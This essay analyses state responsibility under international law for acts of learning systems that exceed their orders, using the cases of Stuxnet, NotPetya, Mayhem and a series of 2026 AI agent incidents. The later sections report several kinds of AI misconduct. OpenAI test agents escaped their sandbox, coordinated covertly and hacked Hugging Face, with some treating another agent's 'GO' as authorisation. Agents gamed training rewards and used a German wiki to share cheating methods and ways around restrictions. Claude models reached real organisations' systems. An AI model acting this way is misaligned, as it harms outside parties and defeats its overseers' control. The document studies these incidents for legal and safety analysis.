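# Unordered Acts by Learning Systems and the Responsibility of States

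## How a learning system exceeds its orders, and when a state answers for an act

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state must answer for wronging another state. Its rules developed around the conduct of soldiers, police officers and ministers, but governments now also act through software that works out its own steps. Suppose a defence ministry uses such a system to keep intruders off its network. The system traces an attack to a rented server in a neighbouring country, logs in with a password from the attacker's own files, and shuts down the server, which also runs a hospital's appointment system. Nobody at the ministry had ordered the shutdown or thought of it.

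The ministry's software is a learning system, meaning that training or experience shapes its behaviour, so its makers did not write out each step it takes. Its move against the foreign server is a widening of scope, which is a move to actions, targets or tools that its operators neither ordered nor foresaw, usually in pursuit of the goal they gave it. The deploying state is the one whose authorities put the system into operation. Whether it answers for the move depends partly on how the software came to make it.

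### How scope widens

A person first sets a goal for the system. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, describes how the system then pursues it in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021). The system has a stored representation of the goal, a way to sense its surroundings, a set of possible actions, and a procedure for choosing among them. It compares its surroundings with the goal and selects an action that should reduce the difference. The people who switch it on know the goal but not the sequence of steps, which they often could not know because the steps depend on what the system encounters.

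Nothing in that loop separates a step the operators would welcome from one that would appal them, since a new filter at home and a disabled server abroad both reduce the number of intrusions. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) gives the household example of an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that adjusts its gait to improve its overall performance. It learns by experiment that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping around the apartment it hits and injures a small child. Galloping served the robot's goal, and nobody had given it a rule about children.

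How far such a step can go depends on what the system can reach. McFarland distinguishes hard limits, which programmers write into the software, from soft limits, which are obstacles in the environment that the system cannot overcome. A limit that the operators merely assume is neither. "Stay inside our own network" constrains the software only if someone has coded it or the network has no route out. Otherwise the system could use anything within reach, including the permissions of the account it runs under, the tools on the machine, a forgotten password, or dormant code, which is inactive software that a later command can switch on. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, writing on the legal review of weapons in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, list ways to put such limits in writing, among them geographic blocks, narrower operating parameters and requirements of human control. These help,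 but someone must first anticipate how the system might exceed its orders.

A system's reach can also grow while it works. The Lieber Institute's workshop report *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against companies and government agencies that the group had chosen. With minimal human supervision, the agent wrote its own code to exploit weaknesses, collected usernames and passwords, used them to gain further access, created backdoors and extracted data. The group wanted these results, so the agent did not exceed its orders, but the case shows how one intermediate step supplies the means for the next.

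### Automation, autonomy and learning

People often confuse three terms for software that works unattended. The simplest is automation, in which software applies fixed rules when a trigger occurs. An ordinary firewall, for example, does little more than check each piece of network traffic against a list and block or pass it.

Samuli Haataja, who writes on attribution in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, adopts McFarland's definition of autonomy. A system is autonomous if it can behave as its operator wishes, or reach goals that the operator set earlier, "without needing to receive the necessary instructions from outside itself". An intrusion prevention system that judges whether activity looks malicious, reconfigures the firewall and strips infected attachments from email has a fair amount of autonomy. The definition describes the relation between software and operator and does not specify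 where the software's rules came from.

Learning, in McFarland's usage, means finding a general model that accounts for past observations and applying it to new ones. The process may stop before the system goes into service or continue afterwards, and in either case the model may not be the one its makers intended. In a 2023 paper, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, the international lawyer Boutin recalled an experiment in which an algorithm trained to tell wolves from huskies had relied on the snow in the background. Learning is distinct from autonomy, since a thermostat has a little autonomy but learns nothing, and an image classifier may have learned a great deal but does nothing until someone gives it a picture. The combination of learning and autonomy makes the scope of the ministry's system hard to predict.

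McFarland treats autonomy as a matter of degree and distrusts any sharp line between "automated" and "autonomous". As a working guide, people tend to call a system "autonomous" when humans cannot reasonably foresee the exact sequence of steps it will take. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist writing in the same volume, objects that this covers most nontrivial programs, since almost all of them contain bugs and nobody can predict all the data they will receive. The objection is good, and it also applies to the law. If unpredictability alone released a state from responsibility, any badly tested program would release it too.

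Whether the system's rules have changed since deployment matters more here. In some cases they are the same, and they produce a surprising step because the situation was surprising. The ministry could in principle have staged the same attack in a laboratory and watched the shutdown happen. In other cases the rules have changed. Matthias was writing about these cases, in which the rules of action are not fixed in production because the machine alters them as it runs. One of his examples is an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting and money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator was no longer running on its factory parameters. A machine designed to learn by trial and error in its working environment will also make errors there.

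McFarland argues that the operator chose the learning process, so the rules it generates express the operator's intent, whatever they turn out to be. Haataja adds that software cannot act contrary to its programming and so cannot step outside its instructions as a disobedient soldier can. Both are right about the source of the behaviour, but they are less convincing on whether its content was intended or instructed. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and Matthias pointed out that an observer can only infer what those weights encode by feeding in test patterns and looking at the output. Someone who switches on such a system intends it to learn, but it is a stretch to say that they intend whatever it then learns.

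Haataja cites an explanatory note from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law on contracts concluded by software. Present law attributes the software's acts to the people behind it, but according to the note, this approach may no longer fit once systems modify their own instructions or develop new ones. Participants at the Lieber Institute's workshop agreed that self-rewriting malware may have effects that are hard to foresee. Some still saw a difference of degree and thought existing law generally sufficient, while others wanted to revisit that conclusion as the technology changes.

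### The two elements of a wrongful act

The main text of the existing law is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. It is generally known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but much of their content binds states as customary law, which arises from consistent practice that states accept as obligatory. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, defends the customary status of the rules on attribution, citing a United Nations count of 163 cases that referred to the Articles between 2001 and January 2016.

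Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct, either an action or an omission, is attributable to the state under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law counts it as the state's act, and it breaches an obligation when it fails to conform to what the state owes. In its case on the American diplomats held in Tehran, the International Court of Justice first asked how far the acts were Iran's, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations. The International Law Commission explains that there is no general requirement of damage, although a particular obligation may include one.

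An act is easiest to attribute to a state when a state organ carries it out. A state organ is a person or entity that is part of the state, such as the armed forces, the defence ministry or an intelligence agency. What an official does in an official capacity counts as the state's act even when the official exceeds instructions.

A state can be responsible for what it fails to do, a point that deserves more attention in debates about software. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Albania was responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody. The International Law Commission also mentions the 1907 Hague Convention on automatic contact mines. A neutral state that lays such mines off its own coast without giving the notice the convention requires is responsible for the act and the omission together. No human decides to set off a contact mine at the moment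 it explodes, so responsibility rests on the earlier laying of the mine and the failure to give notice. The equivalent for a learning system would be switching it on and failing to monitor it.

The Articles are what lawyers call secondary rules. Primary rules contain the obligations states owe one another, such as the ban on the use of force or the duties in a particular treaty. Roberto Ago, who gave the project its basic structure, insisted on keeping the two apart. In the ministry's case, secondary rules can make the shutdown an act of the state, but primary rules determine whether international law forbids a state to shut down a server abroad. States and scholars disagree about how serious a cyber operation must be before it violates another state's sovereignty.

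The Articles also do not impose a general requirement of fault. The International Law Commission holds that, unless the obligation includes a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters". This is usually called objective responsibility. Genocide is the standard exception, because its definition includes an intent to destroy a group. A violation of sovereignty has no such element in Haataja's reading, so the ministry could not defend itself against that claim by proving that it meant no harm. Other obligations set a standard of care, and under those an honest mistake may not be a breach. Haataja also cites a caution from the international lawyers James Crawford and Simon Olleson that fault tends to matter for omissions, and much less where a state deliberately does something. Deploying a learning system is deliberate and failing to stop it in time is an omission, so the outcome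 could depend on which conduct the complaint is about.

All this assumes that somebody knows where the operation came from. Chen and colleagues distinguish legal attribution from technical attribution, the factual finding of an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure, and from political attribution, a government's public accusation. Political attribution cannot by itself justify countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state may take in reply to a wrong). For a learning system, technical attribution has to establish which system acted and whose it was. In the ministry's case, the neighbouring state may have little more than a log entry showing a valid password. Even if it traces the operation to the ministry, it might not be able to tell whether an officer or the software chose the target. Haataja argues that this does not matter for a state organ, because the use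 of the system is attributable to the state either way. Finding a trail at all is harder, and according to the Lieber Institute's workshop, tools that rewrite their own code make it harder still for a victim state to detect an operation.

### A gap for individuals and a gap for states

Debates about machines and blame usually start from the "responsibility gap", a term Matthias used in 2004. Matthias argued that people can be held responsible only if they have control, in the sense that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control, and responsibility with it, to the operator through the operating manual. But neither of them can predict what a learning machine will do, so nobody has enough control to be blamed fairly. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a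 gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. Criminal lawyers raise a similar problem, which Abhimanyu George Jain describes in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume: there may be no human being with the guilty mind that a war crime requires.

These problems concern individuals and firms, and they apply differently to states. Objective responsibility requires no guilty mind, so the ministry's government can be responsible even if no officer is to blame. Some lawyers see an attribution gap for states, which has a different source. The International Law Commission says that an act of state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". If the software alone selected the foreign server, perhaps there was no conduct to attribute to anyone.

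Boutin argues that before attributing an act to a state, one must ask whether a human being did anything. In her view, several authors skip this question when they consider attribution straightforward because everything the armed forces do officially is the state's act. An operator who formally supervises a system but has no real capacity to influence the result may have contributed no conduct that counts for attribution. She therefore looks to the earlier conduct of the people who developed the system, bought it, planned its use or deployed it without verifying that it was reliable. Haataja reaches a similar conclusion by treating programming as control that people exercise in advance.

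The commentary to Article 2 supports tracing the shutdown to the decision by someone at the ministry to switch the system on. The International Law Commission writes there that the crucial requirement is for an event to be "sufficiently connected to conduct" attributable to the state, so the shutdown need not itself be a human act if switching the system on was one. This seems to close the attribution gap for a deploying state, but responsibility then depends more heavily on the other element, breach of an international obligation. Where an obligation forbids a result, it hardly matters that the last human decision came months earlier. If the obligation requires only reasonable care, breach depends on how good that earlier decision was, and a state whose ministry was careful might not be responsible.

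The neighbouring state therefore has three questions to answer: whose act the shutdown was, whether it breached an obligation, and what the neighbour can prove. The ministry's government might concede that the software was its own but deny that any rule protected the server. Or it might say nothing, leaving its neighbour with a clear violation and a log file that does not identify who was responsible. The plea that no human decided on the shutdown affects each question differently. It is a denial that there was an act of state at all, it may matter to breach if the obligation depends on intent or care, and the ministry holds the records that would confirm or refute it.

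## Stuxnet, NotPetya and Mayhem compared

What an injured state can establish without the deploying state's records depends partly on how much of the program's behaviour its makers fixed in advance. An analyst with a copy of the program can work out what it was for if the makers wrote out every step, but the copy is less informative if they supplied a goal and a range of methods, because the program selected among those methods as it ran. The behaviour of Stuxnet and NotPetya, two attack programs that investigators have traced to governments, was largely fixed in advance. Mayhem, which won a hacking contest for machines in 2016, falls between fixed behaviour and learned choice.

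### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, had entered Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the computers had no connection to the internet. It changed the centrifuges' speed while everything appeared normal to the operators. Haataja's chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga puts the probable damage at about 1,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Stuxnet belonged to an American and Israeli operation against Iran's enrichment programme. Its makers had servers for sending it commands, but these could not reach it inside the isolated plant, so the code had to contain everything the program needed. Nobody approved the attack on any particular centrifuge. Stuxnet was therefore an autonomous cyber capability, meaning software that carries out operations on computer networks without real-time human control, although it was not a learning system.

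*Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) reconstructs how Stuxnet found its target. Stuxnet looked for a particular type of industrial controller, then checked whether it was running certain equipment between 807 and 1,210 hertz, the range in which Natanz ran its centrifuges. It released its payload, the part of an attack program that does the damage, only if both conditions held.

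A recruited insider carried the first version into the plant on a USB drive. For a later version, the attackers infected the computers of five outside contractors who worked at Natanz. Stuxnet spread from there to the contractors' other customers and eventually to more than 100,000 systems worldwide. It also infected the American energy company Chevron but did no damage there.

Kaminska and colleagues conclude that Stuxnet's spread beyond Natanz was very probably unintentional and that the restraint of its payload was fully intentional. The second conclusion is hard to dispute, since nobody writes such a specific check by accident. The first is more debatable, because the makers gave Stuxnet several ways of copying itself and released it among firms with other clients, so they could at least have foreseen that it might spread. Either way, a program with entirely fixed instructions reached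 places nobody had sent it, so an unforeseen result does not by itself show that a program made a choice.

### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared in 2017. It encrypted computers irreversibly, so they were effectively lost, although it looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers had hidden the program in an update to M.E.Doc, the most popular accounting software in Ukraine. Once inside a network, it spread by stealing login details from memory and by exploiting a flaw in unpatched versions of Windows. The shipping company Maersk lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage across 65 countries.

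NotPetya had no equivalent of Stuxnet's target check. The false update collected the registration number that identifies each organisation doing business in Ukraine, so the attackers could learn whose networks they had entered, but the program they released did nothing to spare any of them.

Both programs spread because their developers had written them to copy themselves, but where the copies went depended on stolen passwords, shared drives and the business connections of whoever was already infected. Maersk could therefore lose its computers without any person or program having selected it as a target.

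The British government condemned NotPetya's "indiscriminate design", and the White House called the attack reckless, but by 2021 no state had formally said that it violated international law. Kaminska and colleagues therefore propose a non-binding norm that states should design operations short of a use of force so that they do not inflict damage indiscriminately. Such damage would breach the norm whether it was intended or came from a coding error or an unforeseen interaction between systems, because the norm also covers careless design. The norm fits NotPetya well, since anyone who read its code before the launch could have seen that it would attack whatever it reached. It fits Mayhem less well, because it assumes that a program's design determines how it is used, which is only partly true of Mayhem.

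### Mayhem and the DARPA contest

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. It was the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. According to DARPA (2016), seven systems competed for more than eight hours on a purpose-built network, running software that nobody had analysed before. The organisers had hidden flaws in the software, and each system had to find and repair the flaws in its own copy while exploiting those in its opponents' copies.

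The developers could not intervene once play began. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes an air gap that cut the machines off from outside help. Brumley heads ForAllSecure, the company that entered Mayhem. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that Mayhem crashed more than halfway through but still won the $2 million first prize.

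Mayhem had to decide whether each flaw was worth repairing, because the organisers also scored speed and working functions. A repair that slowed a program by 5 percent might lose more points than the flaw itself, so it could be better to keep running the flawed version unless an attack seemed likely. Mayhem adjusted its threshold for the probability of attack to the strategic situation rather than using a fixed cut-off. It also had to decide which opponents to attack and with what, and how to allocate its computing power, generally giving more to programs in which it kept finding flaws. Haataja reports that the developers were "often surprised" by its decisions on whether to repair a flaw.

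Mayhem's learning was modest compared with that of a neural network that has learned its own rules from data. People had written its methods, and Brumley acknowledges that it looked only for the kinds of flaw its programmers had specified. It worked out for itself how to combine and time those methods against opponents whose behaviour kept changing.

Mayhem did not widen its scope either. Its decision to leave a known flaw open may have surprised its developers, but both that decision and its attacks on the other teams were within the task they had set. The network was sealed, so no mistake could affect a bystander. The contest is good evidence that software can pursue a goal by steps its makers do not expect, but it gives no evidence of how often such steps go beyond what the makers would have authorised, because Mayhem had almost no opportunity to do anything unauthorised.

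A deploying state can learn less from checking Mayhem in advance than from checking Stuxnet or NotPetya. Before launch, a reviewer could have established that Stuxnet would attack only one configuration of equipment and that NotPetya would attack indiscriminately. A reviewer of Mayhem could have listed its methods and tested it against sample opponents, but could not have said which flaws it would leave unpatched against a new opponent.

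### Code left behind

Stuxnet did no damage on the machines outside Natanz, but it stayed on them. Its makers could most likely have programmed it to delete itself there, but chose not to. Tattersall and Copeland call such remains residual code and warn that someone may reuse it or adapt it to a new purpose.

Tattersall and Copeland give the example of Duqu, a later program that contained some of Stuxnet's code. Duqu shows that malware code gets reused, but it is weak evidence that anyone collects code from infected machines, since programmers can also reuse their own work. They also quote an antivirus researcher who considered reuse bad practice among malware developers, because security firms learn to recognise code they have seen before. That recognition reduces the risk from an exact copy, but it offers less protection if the new user, or the new user's software, can rewrite the code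 first.

The law of weapons reviews determines whether a state must consider this before it uses the program. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It does not specify which parts of a program the reviewers must examine. A state might examine only the components that carry out or enable an attack, which would usually leave residual code unreviewed. Or it might follow the makers of aviation software and examine every component that could cause serious harm, including residual code. Tattersall and Copeland point out that the narrower approach can give odd results. Code that erases a victim's operating system would normally need review, but code that erases the weapon after use would not, even though the two may look very similar.

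Tattersall and Copeland think states probably have no duty at present to consider what happens to a cyber weapon after its use. International law contains no general requirement to remove the remnants of an attack, although states created a special duty for explosive remnants of war in a 2003 protocol. One argument for considering residual code as well is that it resembles unexploded shells, and another is that a state would not want its adversaries to obtain its tools. Tattersall and Copeland expect these arguments to grow stronger as the programs become more autonomous. A state that accepted them would have to weigh the residual code under the rules that protect civilians, and perhaps build in a command that deletes the program from machines it was never meant to attack.

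The analogy with shells is imperfect. A shell may explode when a farmer's plough strikes it, whereas dormant code does nothing until someone or something starts it. A learning system could start it, and the state that deployed the system could have no connection with the state that left the code there.

Even the broadest review would miss many operations. The duty to review does not apply if a state does not intend to use the program in armed conflict, and Kaminska and colleagues observe that state-sponsored cyber operations mostly take place in peacetime. A government that wanted residual code examined in those cases would have to order the review as a matter of policy.

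### How investigators traced NotPetya

In October 2020 the US Department of Justice indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over NotPetya and other operations. Malik and colleagues identify three technical markers in the indictment. NotPetya reused a password-stealing routine called Mimikatz. It also reused data-destroying code from earlier operations by the hacking group Sandworm, and its infrastructure overlapped with that of a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency.

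Some of these markers are stronger than others. Mimikatz is a popular open-source tool, so its presence, even in a modified version, is weak evidence of who used it. The destructive code is better evidence because fewer people had it, although an outsider could have copied it from an earlier victim. Shared infrastructure may mean that the operator is the same, or that one group has taken over another's servers. The case depends on how unlikely it is that all three would point to the same actor by chance. Malik and colleagues therefore require several independent markers that converge on one state, none of which would be enough alone.

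This approach comes partly from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, the fact that an operation originated from a state's government infrastructure, or reported back to it, is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing the operation to that state. Someone else may have broken into the government's computers and used them as cover.

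An indictment is an accusation by one government under its own criminal law, and no international court has ruled on NotPetya. But the accused are officers of the GRU, which is a state organ. If the evidence against them is accurate, there is no need to also prove that Moscow instructed or controlled them, as there would be for members of a private gang.

States have not agreed on how much proof they need before they hold another state responsible. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a compilation of law and national positions by NATO's cyber defence centre, gives a general test of reasonableness, which requires a state considering a response to act as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances. Estonia has said that absolute certainty is unnecessary. Brazil accepts that tracing an operation is difficult but refuses to lower the standard of proof for that reason. The Netherlands holds that the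 burden varies with the seriousness of the alleged wrong and of the planned response. France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand hold that an accusing state has no general duty to publish its evidence, though it may have to produce it if the dispute reaches a court.

A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country commits a wrongful act itself, even if blaming that country was reasonable given the information it had. Governments therefore have good reason to demand more evidence before they retaliate than before they issue a press statement.

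### Proof when nobody gave an order

No public record shows who authorised Stuxnet or the spread of NotPetya beyond Ukraine. Investigators traced both without such a record, and they could do the same if no one had ordered the harmful step. Malik and colleagues agree with Haataja that when a state organ deploys a program, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out that step.

The markers may become less dependable, however. In the DARPA contest, the organisers passed each team's repairs to its opponents, who could study them and copy the techniques. A learning system that picks up tools from its surroundings in this way leaves traces of other people's work. If such a system had found Sandworm's destructive code on an infected machine and used it, the code would have pointed to Russia no matter who had deployed the system. Human intruders already exploit a related weakness. In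 the Volt Typhoon campaign, which the United States attributes to China, they used tools already on their victims' computers. Malik and colleagues rate the technical evidence in that case as weaker than for Stuxnet or NotPetya.

Intent is even harder to establish. Kaminska and colleagues could infer what Stuxnet's makers wanted from the conditions in its code. A copy of Mayhem would show which methods were available to it, but to explain a particular decision, an investigator would also need to know what it had observed and what its thresholds were at that moment. DARPA released all the code that the competing systems produced so that others could study it, but a state is unlikely to do the same after a covert operation.

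This makes it easy for a state to claim that nobody ordered the act, and the claim is hard to check. Malik and colleagues point to the time between the authorisation of an autonomous system and its attack, which allows a commander to deny knowing what the system went on to do. To answer that denial where a rule depends on intention or care, the injured state would need to know how the deploying state tested the system, what limits it set and who was monitoring it.

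An injured state can produce some of this evidence itself by telling the deploying state what is happening. Germany already says that accusing states should, if circumstances permit, try to clarify the allegations with the accused state. If the operation then stops within the hour, the claim that it was unintended becomes more plausible. If it continues for a week, the deploying state can no longer claim ignorance, and the injured state can complain of the failure to stop it without proving who or what selected the target.

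## The OpenAI intrusion at Hugging Face and other incidents of 2026

Mayhem competed on a sealed network, so the DARPA contest could not show what such software does when it can reach outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, and its agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a browser.

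No state had deployed the agents, so the intrusion is not itself a case of state responsibility, but it is a useful example because it is well documented. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of the agents' instructions, what the agents did and what OpenAI's staff knew at the time. An injured state would rarely get this much information about a foreign government's system.

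### The task and the attack

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to attack a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research found that the instructions clearly allowed agents to exploit only one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI also meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

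Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, and none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the tasks. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by METR's count about 1,200 of them used this service as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

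OpenAI describes the intrusion in its technical report. The agents got past the network controls, found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, and combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the production machines that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. They also altered a private source repository, but the change never reached a Hugging Face product. During the intrusion they used accounts belonging to customers of other services, partly to store files and relay traffic.

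In its first public statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained all this as an attempt to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that the agents had a different motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they mainly searched Hugging Face for clues to how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

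The published explanation of the agents' motive changed within five weeks, even though OpenAI had access to their reasoning. An injured state that has only its own server logs should be careful about inferring a foreign system's goal from what the system took.

### How the companies traced the intrusion

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company did not know which model the system used, and suspected either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, it first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked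 its requests. It then ran a downloadable model on its own machines. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the intruders. Two days later its security monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its network, and on 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the breach. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service.

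The address alone would have been weak evidence, and the *Tallinn Manual* gives a similar warning about government infrastructure. The matching credentials and the shared account made the case much stronger, but making that match required OpenAI's files. The companies compared their findings within a day because both wanted an answer.

How quickly an operation stops after a complaint can help show whether it was intended. It would not have helped here, because Hugging Face had cut the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected them with the breach.

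### What OpenAI's staff knew beforehand

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "unintended" and presents the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR's reading of about 1,300 agent transcripts supports this, because the agents started with ExploitGym tasks and later took assignments from one another. But OpenAI's own chronology shows that its staff had seen much of the pattern before.

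On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was impossible because the agent could not reach the files it needed. The agent tried to get internet access through the package service and failed, but by the end of the month other agents had succeeded and were leaving one another messages. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led on-call staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

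The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, closed the routes they knew of, and reported the flaw to the software's developer. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but anyone who had seen all the warnings by 5 July could have predicted that the agents would look for another way out. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not understand the significance of the message board. A government could hardly defend itself by citing a similar difference between what its duty officers and their superiors understood, because both are part of the same state.

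OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter public account of the same day it wrote that they "should have". If a state bound by a standard of care used the first wording, it would admit only that it had an opportunity to respond earlier, whereas the second would come close to admitting a breach. This part of the account also relies on OpenAI's own statements, since METR concentrated on the week of the attack and did not examine how the company had handled the earlier warnings.

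Other decisions made the intrusion more likely. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning during these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In another experiment after the intrusion, running the models with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions reduced their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. These are the company's own measurements, made with hindsight, but they count against any claim that operators cannot control such behaviour.

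After the 19 July alert led it to the agents, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. Its responders must now pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Whether the agents widened their scope

Vague instructions do not explain the intrusion at Hugging Face, although they can cause unwelcome results, as can human mistakes and misuse of the system. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and one described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". Another noted that its instructions were to exploit the target, "not external HF". It paused until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated that message as authorisation.

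A small minority of agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that more than 90 percent soon joined it. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading, and warns that this model tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. The percentages are therefore approximate. The quoted reasoning is firmer evidence because readers can examine it directly.

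The agents went beyond the scope of their tasks, though human mistakes contributed. The impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another route, and a shared login to the package service helped them find one another. But none of these mistakes directed an agent to Hugging Face, and there is no sign that a person exploited the mistakes to launch the attack.

However, the agents widened their targets more than their methods. OpenAI had asked them to hack, and they did to an outside company roughly what they were supposed to do to a test program. A defence ministry's software would be in a similar position, because its operators would also have equipped it to act against hostile computers and would be relying on it to choose the right ones.

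OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training, in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface did not allow. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time there, and was also rewarded. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

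This gives some support to McFarland's argument that operators choose the learning process and so are responsible for the rules it produces. OpenAI had in effect rewarded the habit, but it discovered many of these rewards only when it investigated the intrusion, so it is still hard to argue that it intended the result.

### The German wiki

By then, agents had already used a public website in much the same way as the package service. Reuters broke the story on 4 September in an article that The Jerusalem Post also ran, as *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents had used it to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise what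 they were doing. The edits date from May and June, and nobody detected them until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records and relied on outside evidence. About half the agents used names that suggested a link with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the episode. Anyone can choose a username, and many organisations rent computers from Microsoft. The visits are stronger evidence, although employees might also have visited because they had heard rumours about the site. As with NotPetya, the case depends on several pieces of imperfect evidence that support the same conclusion.

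OpenAI said it could not respond to a report it had not been allowed to see. But its spokesperson also said the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in the report on that incident, which comes close to accepting that the agents were OpenAI's.

This episode is harder to test for a widening of scope, because the agents' instructions have to be inferred. Their messages were mostly about technical questions of the kind that AI companies use in training and testing. Von Arx thought it "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this", which is surely right about the cheating. It is less certain whether the agents broke through any barrier, since DseWiki, like Wikipedia, accepts edits from the public. They may have found a legitimate way to post and used it for a purpose nobody had in mind.

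Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known of the episode for weeks without disclosing it. Four people said that some within the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen its investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. An injured state trying to establish what happened would face the same problem on a larger scale, because the party with the best access to the evidence also has the most to lose from an investigation.

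### Anthropic's tests and a British government test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The tests were hacking exercises with fictional scenarios. In one, Claude played an employee of an invented company who was attacking its network. The incidents affected three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

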